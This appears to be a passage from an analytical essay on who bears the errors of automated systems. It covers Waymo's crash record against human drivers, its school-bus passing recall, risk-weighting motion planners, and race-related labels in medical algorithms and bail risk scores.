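Driving has records of how people perform the same task, which most of the chatbot studies lacked. American police have logged human drivers' crashes for decades, and companies that run automated cars must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. These records are enough to show that one company's driverless cars crash far less often than human drivers do, but they contain much less about who gets hurt in the crashes that remain.

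### How much safer the cars are

The best outside estimate comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes a study of crash reports that companies filed from 2021 to 2024. After removing duplicates, crashes off public roads and crashes with the automation switched off, the researchers had 736 crashes. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of these to the police. They could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo because no other company published its driverless mileage. Waymo's cars had 64 police-reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had in the same places and years. They had 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

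Waymo also publishes its own figures, which in June 2026 covered more than 220 million driverless miles, up to the end of March. Compared with human drivers, its cars had 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 84% fewer involving cyclists and 84% fewer involving motorcyclists. In September Waymo extended the count to the end of June, or about 271 million miles, and the figures became 93%, 86% and 82%. The changes mean little, since a single motorcycle crash moves the last figure by about two percentage points.

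The table compares the two organisations' results by city. The first column is from IIHS and the second from Waymo.

| | Police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 | Crashes with any injury, to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | −76% | −71% |
| San Francisco | −35% | −90% |
| Los Angeles | −71% | −65% |
| Austin | +4% | −84% |
| Atlanta | not included | −87% |
| All cities | −68% | −82% |

The columns differ most for San Francisco and Austin, partly because they measure different things. The IIHS figures include crashes that damaged only vehicles. Waymo's figures cover more recent driving, and Waymo adjusts the human crash rate to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Waymo began limited service in Austin only in 2024, so the IIHS figure for that city is based on few crashes.

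Waymo's figures about its own safety deserve some suspicion, but the company provides the data and methods for others to check, and its 82% overall reduction in injury crashes is close to the 81% that IIHS found. Waymo raises the human crash figures because NHTSA estimates that drivers never report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that adjustment, the reductions would still be large, at about 74% overall, 89% for pedestrians, 80% for cyclists and 73% for motorcyclists.

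Both organisations compare Waymo with all human drivers, not with the careful and competent drivers that the British draft uses as its standard. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for attentive, unimpaired drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. This may not matter much for pedestrian injuries, because to match Waymo's record, careful drivers would have to injure pedestrians less than a thirteenth as often as average drivers do.

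### A different mix of crashes

Waymo's cars have not reduced every kind of crash equally. The table compares the number of injury crashes its cars had over 271 million miles with the number Waymo estimates human drivers would have had over the same miles. It leaves out some smaller categories, and the totals and shares are calculated from Waymo's published rates.

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Change | Share with human drivers | Share with Waymo |
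|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles colliding at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% | 39% | 8% |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% | 17% | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% | 9% | 4% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% | 7% | 1% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% | 6% | 5% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% | 4% | 4% |
| All injury crashes | about 1,024 | about 183 | −82% | 100% | 100% |

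Rear-end crashes went from about a sixth of the total to nearly half, yet there were 81 fewer of them. Their share grew only because other crashes fell even faster. In general,

new share ÷ old share = (1 − fall in this type) ÷ (1 − fall in all crashes)

Rear-end crashes make up about 2.9 times as large a share of the total as they do with human drivers (0.52 ÷ 0.18). Because the total fell by 82%, a type of crash would happen more often than with human drivers only if its share grew to more than 5.6 times its old size, and no type in the table is close to that.

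Waymo's cars have a different distribution of crashes from human drivers, but none of these categories is worse off. Crashes involving pedestrians fell by more than average, and their share of the crashes fell by more than half. The counts for some groups are small, but chance is unlikely to explain the improvement. Assuming the human estimates are accurate, the lower ends of the 95% confidence intervals are reductions of 84% for pedestrians, 74% for cyclists and 63% for motorcyclists.

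However, we can't tell from the type of crash who was hurt. The 88 rear-end crashes could have injured Waymo's passengers, people in the other vehicle or both. NHTSA's crash reports give only the worst injury in each crash, not the number of people hurt. Waymo says that at least 841 people avoided injury because it counts 841 fewer crashes and assumes that each would have hurt at least one person.

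Airbag data offer a rough way to separate the effects on people in Waymo's cars from those on people in other vehicles. Airbags went off in Waymo's cars 0.05 times per million miles, 95% less often than the 1.06 for human-driven cars. Subtracting these rates from those for airbags in any vehicle gives the rate of crashes in which airbags went off only in another vehicle. That rate was about 0.24 per million miles for Waymo and 0.55 for human-driven cars, a 56% reduction. People in other vehicles seem to have benefited too, but less than people in Waymo's cars. This is weak evidence about injuries, because airbags only show which vehicle had a hard impact.

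Waymo's cars also make many trips with nobody inside, so passenger injuries per mile driven understate the risk of riding in one. If a fleet drives 100 million miles, half of them empty, and injures 10 passengers, the rate is 10 injuries per 100 million miles driven but 20 per 100 million miles with passengers. The figures for pedestrians don't have this problem, because an empty car can still hit somebody.

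### Comparing crashes without mileage

Cruise, Zoox and other companies didn't publish their mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates in this way. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, therefore studied only the mix of crashes, comparing crashes the companies reported to NHTSA with a national sample of police-recorded crashes. The companies reported 2,450 crashes from 2021 to 2026, but the human data stopped in 2024, which left 828 for the comparison. Of these, 456 or 576 involved driverless cars, depending on whether a car with a remote operator counts as driverless.

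Jang used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to sort the crashes into types from the companies' written accounts. Companies had to report scrapes that most drivers would never mention to the police, so Jang tried five definitions of a crash serious enough to count and accepted a difference only if it appeared under all five. Two differences met this test. Among driverless cars' crashes, the share involving a single vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share, and the share in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share.

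Jang compared how often automated cars rear-ended another vehicle with how often they were rear-ended. Among human drivers the ratio is 1, since every such crash has one striking vehicle and one struck vehicle. For driverless cars it was 0.121 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.23), or roughly one crash as the striking car for every eight as the struck car.

The ratio could be low because the cars drive into others less, or because they brake oddly and other drivers run into them more. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the paper behind the IIHS announcement, reports that Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40% less often. Those rates are 0.09 and 0.60 of the human ones, which gives a ratio of 0.15, close to Jang's. So at least for Waymo, the ratio isn't low because more drivers hit the cars from behind.

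The same approach applies to single-vehicle crashes. If the total falls by 68% and the share of these crashes falls to between 0.19 and 0.56 times its old value, they must have fallen by 82% to 94%. IIHS measured a fall of 85%. This is only a rough check, because Jang included companies other than Waymo.

The language model in Jang's method agreed with the reports' own coded fields about the type of crash only 74% of the time. It tended to overcount single-vehicle crashes, so correcting its mistakes would strengthen the finding about those crashes. The finding about turning across traffic is less secure, because Jang's check using only the coded fields no longer supported it once the human data were reweighted to resemble the conditions in which automated cars drive. The companies' wording also affected the model's answers. In 26 crashes the point of contact showed that the automated car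 was the striking vehicle, but the model identified only 7 of them. Jang therefore calculated the rear-end ratio from the recorded points of contact.

Some apparent changes in the mix of crashes were artefacts of the records. When Jang treated any crash that led to a tow as serious, reversing seemed to account for 10.3 times as large a share of serious crashes for self-driving cars as for human drivers. But companies often tow their own cars after minor damage, because a car with a broken sensor can't keep driving itself. Once Jang ignored those tows, no serious reversing crashes remained. A regulator relying on the first result might have concluded that the cars were a new danger to people standing behind them.

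### The school buses

Crash totals can also omit dangerous mistakes that have not yet hurt anyone. American drivers must normally stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing the road. From September 2025, some of Waymo's cars stopped for school buses, then drove past them while children were still getting on or off.

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, the cars already had a feature that stopped them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 Waymo released software that changed how its cars predicted other road users' movements. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the road. Each part of the design had a sensible purpose, but together they moved risk towards schoolchildren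 without anyone deciding to. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles running that software.

NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after media reports of a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus. Waymo installed a fix across the fleet between 5 and 17 November and filed a formal recall on 10 December. It knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the fault and no collisions.

The school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more violations in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. The district asked Waymo to suspend service around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could be sure the cars would obey the law, but Waymo refused.

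In January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate, began its own inquiry. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one incident on 12 January:

1. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus coming the other way on a street in Austin.
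2. Three other vehicles passed the bus.
3. The Waymo car sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. A fourth vehicle passed. The assistant then answered "No", which was wrong.
5. The Waymo car drove past the bus with its stop arms still out, and another vehicle followed.

Five of the six vehicles that broke the law were ordinary passenger vehicles, so human drivers failed here too. The sixth, an automated car, had stopped correctly until a human remote assistant told it, in effect, to go. But a company that relies on remote assistants is responsible for their mistakes too, and a child crossing the road would be in the same danger whoever made the mistake.

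Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that another Waymo car passed a bus on a special-needs route two days later, and that NTSB is also examining an incident on 25 March. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports 19 documented violations in Austin and 6 in Atlanta. NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix.

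That doesn't prove the fix achieved nothing. The faulty software had been in wide use for only about two months, and the period after the fix was probably much longer. If there were 10 violations in the first two months and 15 in the next six, most would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate had halved. NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential, so outsiders can't calculate the real rates.

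### Koopman's objection and Waymo's reply

The safety engineer Phil Koopman thinks Waymo's overall record doesn't excuse its school-bus violations. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, he counts two failed fixes and roughly estimates that Waymo's cars have been "perhaps 10x worse" than human drivers at obeying school-bus laws. He argues that a person who broke these laws dozens of times would probably have lost their licence, while Waymo faced no visible penalty from the state. He also questions how far the company can rely on past mileage. If a software update created the fault, as Waymo states in its recall report, millions of safe miles with earlier software did not predict how the new version would behave around buses.

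When Waymo announced the recall, it defended its cars by saying that they now did better than human drivers around school buses and had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. In November 2026 it said that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco, who has looked into the Austin cases, told KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that Waymo's cars were not entirely at fault in all of them.

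The pedestrian figure doesn't address Koopman's concern because it covers pedestrians of every age on every street. An overall improvement could hide an increase in harm to the few who are getting off a bus. The lack of citations is more relevant, but the period without them includes the summer holidays, and violations can be cited only if they are recorded. Austin's buses have cameras that record violations automatically, whereas Atlanta's reports rely on people who happen to be watching.

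Even if Koopman's estimate is right, it doesn't settle the matter either, because it counts illegal passes rather than injuries, and some passes are more dangerous than others. A driver looking at a phone may never see the child, while Waymo says its cars' sensors kept working normally as the cars passed. If Waymo's cars pass buses illegally ten times as often as people do, children are no worse off only if those passes are on average at most a tenth as dangerous, which is possible but which nobody has shown.

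A reader who replied to Koopman asked whether many fewer deaths and injuries would justify somewhat worse performance in a few rare situations. That would be a hard question if society had to choose, but Koopman points out that Waymo could have paused its service while school buses were running, put safety drivers in the cars, or used tracking apps to avoid the buses. By Waymo's figures, human drivers in Austin have about 2.7 more injury crashes per million miles than its cars do, so passengers who switched to ordinary taxis during a pause would face more risk. The total added risk depends on how many miles the pause would affect, which Waymo could estimate and publish. A temporary pause would still preserve most of the safety benefit, so Waymo's overall safety record is a poor reason to refuse one.

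Another incident shows how much the judgment of a self-driving car can depend on which human driver it is compared with. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph, according to its model. But a careful driver might already have been going more slowly. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) says that the agency is investigating whether the car was cautious enough, given the time of day, the school and the children nearby.

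### How a car's software assigns risk

Waymo didn't intend its cars to pass school buses, but engineers can also shift risk on purpose. The part of the software that chooses a car's path and speed is called a *motion planner*. One that takes account of risk works roughly like this:

1. It predicts where each nearby road user might go over the next few seconds, and how likely each movement is.
2. It considers several paths that the car could take.
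3. For each path and each person, it multiplies the chance of a collision by how badly that collision would hurt the person.
4. It combines these risks into a score, usually along with the time the trip takes, and follows the path with the best score.
5. It repeats the process continually as the traffic moves.

Step 4 determines who bears the risk. Suppose a car is passing between a truck and a cyclist. If it stays in the middle of its lane, it has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting the cyclist, with a severity of 0.5 on a scale where 1 is death. Multiplying the two gives the cyclist a risk of 0.5 per million passes. The table gives invented risks for three positions and leaves out the truck driver.

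| Position | Risk to passenger | Risk to cyclist | Total | Difference | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cm nearer the cyclist | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Middle of the lane | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 30 cm nearer the truck | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.45 |

A planner that protects only its own passenger moves towards the cyclist. One that minimises total risk stays in the middle, and one that equalises risk, or minimises it for whoever is worse off, moves towards the truck. In 2023, Geisslinger and colleagues published a planner that combines weighted terms for total risk, equal treatment, the worst-off person and responsibility for the danger. In a simplified version without the responsibility term, where lower scores are better, equal weights give the position near the truck 1.35 and the middle 1.50. Tripling the weight on total risk makes the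 middle slightly better, at 2.90 against 2.95.

*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* describes a debate about whether Geisslinger and colleagues took some of their principles out of context, and whether the principles can conflict in practice. It also criticises the planner for estimating risk only from the automated car's point of view. An automated car may have a precise plan for overtaking in another driver's blind spot, but that driver doesn't know the plan and might swerve. A collision can also harm one side far more than the other.

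To deal with this, the researchers built a planner that estimates the risk from each road user's position, using only what the automated car can detect. They compared three ways of scoring a path:

egoistic cost = risk to the automated car

altruistic cost = average risk to the others

collective cost = (egoistic cost + altruistic cost) ÷ 2

Three planners were compared in 683 traffic scenarios, most of them at T-junctions. In one, the egoistic planner turned left before the oncoming traffic arrived, while the other two waited. The collective planner accelerated into a narrow gap when others could predict its movements well, and slowed down and joined behind them when they couldn't. As the first section described, it took on up to 8.7% more risk itself to protect others. The altruistic planner had the worst overall result because it put so much risk on its own car.

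These simulations compare one planner with another, not with human drivers, so they can't show whether passengers would be worse off than in an ordinary taxi. Waymo's figures suggest that a company with a similar record could protect cyclists more and still keep its passengers much safer than they would be in human-driven cars. If airbags went off in Waymo's cars 8.7% more often, the rate would rise from 0.05 to about 0.054 per million miles, still far below 1.06 for human-driven cars. The simulations are also simplified, since the other vehicles never react to the automated car and the researchers set by hand how uncertain other road users were about it.

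Bonnefon and colleagues compare choosing a car's lane position, discussed in the first section, to fitting a bull bar, a rigid metal frame on the front of a vehicle. A bull bar protects the vehicle but makes collisions worse for pedestrians. Nobody can predict which pedestrian it will kill, but crash statistics can reveal the harm, and regulators can act on them. The same is true of a line of code that moves a car 30 cm to one side, although outsiders can't see the code as they can a bull bar.

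### What two ethics commissions recommended

In 2017 a German government commission published 20 rules for automated driving. It said regulators should approve automated cars only if the cars are expected to cause less harm overall than human drivers. It also said that in an unavoidable accident, software must not choose between people by age, sex or physical condition, or trade one victim against another. But the commission thought general programming to reduce the number of injuries could be justified. It added that people who help create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who don't.

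The German rules allow quite different distributions of harm. Option B, the invented design with the least total harm, would cause less harm than human drivers and doesn't select people by age or sex. It raises the risk to people in cars, but they help create that risk. A design that made pedestrians less safe to protect passengers would be much harder to justify under the last rule. The rules therefore limit the direction in which engineers may shift harm, but don't specify how much they may shift.

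In 2020, the European Commission's expert group went further, recommending that no category of road user should face more risk than before and that automated cars should help reduce existing inequalities. By Waymo's figures, its cars meet the first recommendation for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and make some progress on the second because safety improved more than average for pedestrians. Neither claim covers groups that the figures don't count separately, such as wheelchair users or children getting off a bus.

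### What would settle it

Companies could answer much of this by reporting more. IIHS wants a better national crash-reporting system because its researchers had to read every report by hand, which won't be possible as fleets grow. To find out who gets hurt, NHTSA would need each injured person's age and whether they were walking, cycling or in a vehicle, and which one. Every company would also have to report its mileage, broken down by software version and by whether the trip carried passengers, so that years of good driving don't hide a new fault.

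The records should also include crashes that an automated car helps cause without making contact. Waymo leaves these out of its comparison because police records of human crashes usually omit them too.

Even with perfect crash records, comparing the fleet with human drivers would take too long for groups that are rarely injured. By the calculation used earlier for car occupants, 271 million miles without an injury would be enough only for groups that human drivers injure at least 1.1 times per 100 million miles. For children at school buses, at the invented rate of 0.01 injuries per 100 million miles, the fleet would need 30 billion miles. That would take about 144 years at the 4 million miles a week that Waymo's cars were driving in June.

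Illegal passes happen much more often than injuries, so a regulator could compare Waymo's cars with human drivers sooner by counting passes. Suppose that 1% of human drivers who meet a stopped school bus pass it illegally. If Waymo's cars met 299 stopped buses and passed none, the regulator could be 95% confident that their rate was lower. Cameras like those on Austin's buses allow a fair comparison because they record people and driverless cars at the same stops. But they mainly capture violations, so Waymo would also have to publish how often its cars met a stopped bus and waited. To judge whether Waymo's remaining illegal passes were as dangerous as those of human drivers, the regulator would then need each car's speed and its distance from the nearest child.

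## Medicine and bail: what happened when the errors were moved

A crash report usually makes clear that somebody was hurt, but hospital and court records are less direct. A patient's bills record the cost of care rather than how ill the patient was, and a court file records new arrests rather than new crimes. Designers who want to change who bears the errors in these fields can either replace a label that measures the wrong thing or keep it and use different cut-offs for different groups.

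A hypothetical clinic shows why the choice matters. It has 100 places in a programme for seriously ill patients, and 50 patients in each of two groups need one. The table shows how many of these patients do not get a place.

| How the clinic chooses | Group 1 | Group 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks patients by past cost | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Same ranking, different cut-offs | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Ranks patients by illness | 8 | 10 | 18 |

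Using different cut-offs helps 10 more patients in Group 2 and takes help away from 10 in Group 1. Ranking by illness helps 15 more in Group 2 and takes help away from only 3 seriously ill patients in Group 1, because the other 12 places come from people who were not seriously ill. Correcting a label can therefore still break the no-group-worse-off rule, but here it helps five patients for each seriously ill patient who loses help.

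### Cost in place of illness

American health systems buy software that picks out patients with complex needs for extra help. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined a widely used program and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The program scored patients by their predicted health-care costs. Health systems spend less on Black patients, who have less access to care, so the program could predict costs accurately and still underestimate how much help these patients needed.

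In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that the bias cut the number of Black patients chosen for extra care by more than half, and that removing it would raise the Black share of those getting help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients with sicker Black patients until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. Training a model to predict a different outcome had a smaller effect. In models the researchers trained themselves, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

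A count of chronic conditions isn't a perfect label either, since people who seldom see a doctor also get fewer diagnoses. A place in a programme also doesn't guarantee better health. A health system that changes its label could choose at random which clinics switch first, then compare emergency visits, blood pressure and deaths between the groups over the next two years. It would also need to follow the white patients who lost their places. If they do no worse, they were getting help they didn't need under the old label.

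### Knee pain that the X-ray grade missed

The program Obermeyer studied used a billing record where it needed a medical one. In knee osteoarthritis, the faulty label was a medical judgment, the grade radiologists assign from X-rays. Black patients tend to report more pain than white patients with the same grade. The extra pain comes either from something outside the knee or from something inside it that the grade doesn't measure.

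Emma Pierson and colleagues tested this in 2021 by training a neural network to predict the patient's own pain score from the X-ray. According to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research*, they trained it on 25,049 observations from 2,877 people and tested it on 11,320 observations from 1,295 others. They defined the racial pain gap as the difference in average pain between groups after controlling for severity. They could then measure severity by the radiologist's grade or by the network's prediction and see which left a smaller gap.

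Suppose Black patients report 10 points more pain on average than other patients. If the gap is still 9.1 points among patients with the same grade, the grade explains 9% of it. If the gap is 5.7 points among patients with the same prediction from the network, the network explains 43%. Pierson and colleagues found that the grade and the network explained about these shares. *Assessing Pain Research* reports that the network also predicted pain 61% better than traditional measures, and calls the result uncommon because machine learning more often maintains or worsens disparities.

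Software trained to match radiologists perfectly would have kept missing the same pain. Pierson and colleagues avoided this because, as *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* points out, they built their algorithm specifically to remedy a disparity. The result is good evidence that the experts' grade was incomplete, since a network given only knee X-rays can't learn about causes of pain that don't show in the image. However, software can often infer a patient's race from an X-ray, so a network could explain part of the gap by recognising Black patients and predicting more pain for them. To rule this out, its predictions must also separate more painful knees from less painful ones among Black patients alone.

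Finding the source of the pain doesn't guarantee that surgery will relieve it. A trial could give some surgeons the network's score along with the usual grade and others only the grade, then compare pain and complications a year later among all their patients, whether or not they had surgery. If the score led to more operations but no less pain, the change would harm the Black patients it was meant to help.

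### One lung standard for everyone

To test lung function, a clinic measures how much air a patient can blow out and compares it with the amount predicted for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. For many years the prediction also depended on race and was lower for Black patients. Suppose a Black patient blows out 3.0 litres. If the race-based equation predicts 3.6 litres, the result is 83% of the predicted amount. If a race-neutral equation predicts 3.9 litres, the result is 77%, which is below a common cut-off of 80%, so the same patient is now classed as having an impairment.

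The 2022 race-neutral equations change many results in this way. In the patient records studied in *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation*, 22.8% of Black patients moved to a more severe category and 0.3% to a less severe one. Among white patients, 19.3% moved to a less severe category and 0.2% to a more severe one. *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation* found shifts in the same directions at a safety-net hospital, which treats many poor and uninsured patients. Normal results became less common among Black patients and more common among white and Hispanic patients.

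A more severe rating can help or harm the same person, depending on what it is used for. The change could increase disability payments to Black veterans nationwide by about $1.1 billion a year and reduce those to white veterans by about $0.5 billion. It could also make about 754,000 more Black adults ineligible for firefighting and 1.27 million white adults newly eligible, though most of these people will never apply. Surgeons are also less likely to recommend removing a lung cancer from a Black patient when they use race-neutral results, which may spare some patients a dangerous operation but deny others a cure.

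The new race-neutral equations are not clearly more accurate overall. *Race-Specific Spirometry Equations Do Not Improve Models of Dyspnea* found that race-specific equations were no better at explaining breathlessness or lung damage on scans. Both kinds predict hospital admissions and deaths about equally well. At the usual cut-off, the race-neutral equations detect more of the Black patients who will develop problems but also wrongly flag more of those who won't. Among white patients, they miss more of those who will develop problems but wrongly flag fewer of those who won't. On this evidence, the reform mostly exchanges one kind of error for another within each group.

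The change could still turn out to be a correction. The older equations relied on supposedly healthy volunteers, and some of the Black volunteers may have had undetected lung damage. In that case, the lower standard made early disease look normal. Researchers could test this by following Black patients who are normal under the old equation but impaired under the new one. If they go on to have more lung disease than Black patients who are normal under both, the old equation was missing early disease. Researchers could also follow the white patients whom the new equation reclassifies as normal to see whether they are really well.

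Changing the equation does not help people whose claims failed under the old one. Mass General Brigham's *Efforts Underway to End Race Based Lung Function Assessments* describes a 2025 article by Khazanchi and colleagues, which called for a remedy for patients whose disability ratings or workers' compensation may have been too low. Mass General Brigham and the University of California, San Francisco, have already switched equations. A remedy would be harder because someone would have to find old test results, recalculate them and pay.

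### Giving back time on the kidney list

The US kidney transplant system has attempted such a remedy. Patients can begin building up waiting time when they start dialysis, or earlier if a blood test shows an estimated kidney function of 20 or below. One widely used equation multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for Black patients. A Black patient whose estimate would otherwise have been 18 therefore received 20.9, which was too high to begin building up waiting time before dialysis.

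In January 2023 the national transplant network began requiring hospitals to find Black candidates whom such equations had delayed and to credit them with the lost time. By March 2024 more than 14,000 candidates had received an average of about two years of credit. Time on the list strongly affects who is offered a kidney.

The credit did not increase the supply of kidneys, so whenever it changed who received one, another patient waited longer. Some of those patients were Black candidates who didn't qualify for credit. But the patients who moved down the list had benefited from a mistake in the record, even though they had done nothing wrong. That makes the credit easier to defend than moving a group up the list to reach a target share of transplants. Whether a hospital may legally use race to undo the effect of a race-based equation is a separate question.

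The replacement equation shows how hard it is to separate correction from reallocation. In tests against direct measurements, the old equation typically overestimated kidney function by 3.7 points in Black patients and 0.5 in others. The 2021 race-free equation underestimated it by 3.6 points in Black patients and overestimated it by 3.9 in others. The error for Black patients is almost as large as before, but it now tends to put them on the list slightly early instead of slightly late, while other patients may join late. Adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, makes the estimate more accurate for both groups, which is closer to a correction.

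To judge the credit itself, the network would need to follow everyone who was on the list in January 2023, not only the people who gained time. It could count how many received a kidney, died waiting or became too ill for surgery, then compare those numbers with a simulation of the same list without the credit.

### Testing an algorithm against judges

At a bail hearing, a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, largely by predicting whether the defendant will miss court or commit another crime. If the judge jails the defendant, nobody learns whether the prediction was right, just as hiring records don't show how rejected applicants would have done.

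Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, dealt with this partly by using the fact that courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. An invented example shows how the comparison works:

1. A lenient judge and a strict judge each see 100 defendants. Because chance decides who sees whom, the two groups are similar.
2. The lenient judge releases 90 people and the strict judge releases 80.
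3. The algorithm takes the lenient judge's 90 and jails the 10 whom it rates riskiest. It now also has 80 people free.
4. The researchers know what all 90 did, because the lenient judge released them. They can therefore compare the algorithm's 80 with the strict judge's 80.

If 15 of the 80 defendants released by the strict judge commit a crime, but only 12 of the 80 released by the algorithm do, the algorithm chose better at the same jailing rate. This comparison doesn't require guessing what the people jailed by the lenient judge would have done. For the same reason, it can't show whether the algorithm could safely release defendants whom even the most lenient judges jail, which would require stronger assumptions.

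In one simulation, Kleinberg and colleagues found that an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. A city could not have both in full, because they are alternative uses of the same improvement. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime. The algorithm could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities.

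New York judges' bail decisions give little reason to reproduce human errors. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) used the random assignment of judges to estimate how many white and Black defendants would misbehave if released. They concluded that two-thirds of the gap in release rates came from the unequal effect of judges' decisions rather than differences in risk. An algorithm can have the same fault even if it never sees a defendant's race, partly because it learns only from defendants judges released. In the New York data, correcting for the missing outcomes of detained defendants removed this discrimination and made the predictions more accurate.

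Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* describes the economist Ashesh Rambachan's analysis of 758,027 pretrial decisions in New York. He estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. The article's claim that algorithms would therefore be 20% more accurate doesn't follow, because the figure is a share of judges, not of decisions. Rambachan stressed that whether replacing judges would be an improvement depends on the goals of the justice system.

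### What fairness costs, and who pays

Kleinberg's comparison holds the jailing rate fixed. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, let it vary, which makes their results harder to interpret. They studied COMPAS, a program that scores American defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Black defendants were 2.07 times as likely as others to have a high score. A simple model they trained on COMPAS's scores exaggerated this disparity, raising the ratio to 2.66.

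They then trained models under two fairness requirements, equalized odds and demographic parity, and checked the predictions for 1,244 defendants against new arrests within two years. The table compares each adjusted model with the standard model it replaced. A high-risk rating counts as wrong if the defendant had no new arrest, and a low-risk rating if the defendant had one.

| | Standard model | With equalized odds | Standard model | With demographic parity |
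|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants wrongly rated high risk | 96 | 27 | 63 | 2 |
| Others wrongly rated high risk | 45 | 12 | 27 | 1 |
| Black defendants wrongly rated low risk | 62 | 133 | 107 | 250 |
| Others wrongly rated low risk | 89 | 128 | 124 | 171 |
| Total errors | 292 | 300 | 321 | 424 |

Equalized odds barely changed the total number of errors, but it produced 102 fewer wrong high-risk ratings and 110 more wrong low-risk ratings. If arrests are a good measure of crime, this helped defendants but harmed the public, including people in Black neighbourhoods, where many of the victims would live.

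Demographic parity had a more drastic effect. The adjusted model made the groups nearly equal by rating almost no one as high risk, only 14 of 621 Black defendants and 9 of 623 others, compared with 218 and 82 before. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai report that accuracy for Black defendants fell by 30.93%. This figure seems to measure agreement with COMPAS's own scores, because the dataset they used for it doesn't record who reoffended. Measured against new arrests, accuracy fell from 72.6% to 59.4%.

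Like Mayson, they argue that arrests are a poor measure of crime. They cite figures in which Black people make up 29% of drug arrests but an estimated 12.5% of illegal drug users. They also say that bail and parole decisions should depend on the risk of violence, whereas COMPAS aims to predict any new misdemeanour or felony. Some ratings that look wrong when compared with arrest records may therefore be right about the risk of violence.

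Bias in arrests could plausibly justify the milder adjustment, equalized odds, but the stronger one, demographic parity, needs much better evidence. Under equalized odds, 140 fewer Black defendants had a high-risk rating. Of these, 69 had no new arrest and 71 did. If even one of those 71 arrests did not reflect real danger, the change would not have increased total errors among Black defendants. Demographic parity removed the high-risk rating from 204 Black defendants, 143 of whom had a new arrest. At least 41 of those 143 arrests, or 29%, would have to be misleading for total errors not to increase. These calculations treat both kinds of error as equally serious and assume that nobody without a new arrest was dangerous.

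Comparing models that flag different numbers of people also confuses fairness with leniency. The equalized-odds model gave 219 high-risk ratings and the standard model gave 431, so many wrong high-risk ratings would have disappeared under any rule that flagged half as many people. A better test would have both models flag the same number of people and compare who was wrongly flagged.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai accept that a fairness requirement could correct too much or too little for bias in arrests. Predicting violent crime directly would actually change what the model is trained to predict, but arrests for violence are rare, which makes such a model harder to train, and convictions may also be racially biased. They also cite work showing that designers can usually find several equally accurate models, some with smaller disparities than others. When such models exist, a court can reduce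 the disparity without losing overall accuracy, so it has little reason to keep a model with larger disparities.

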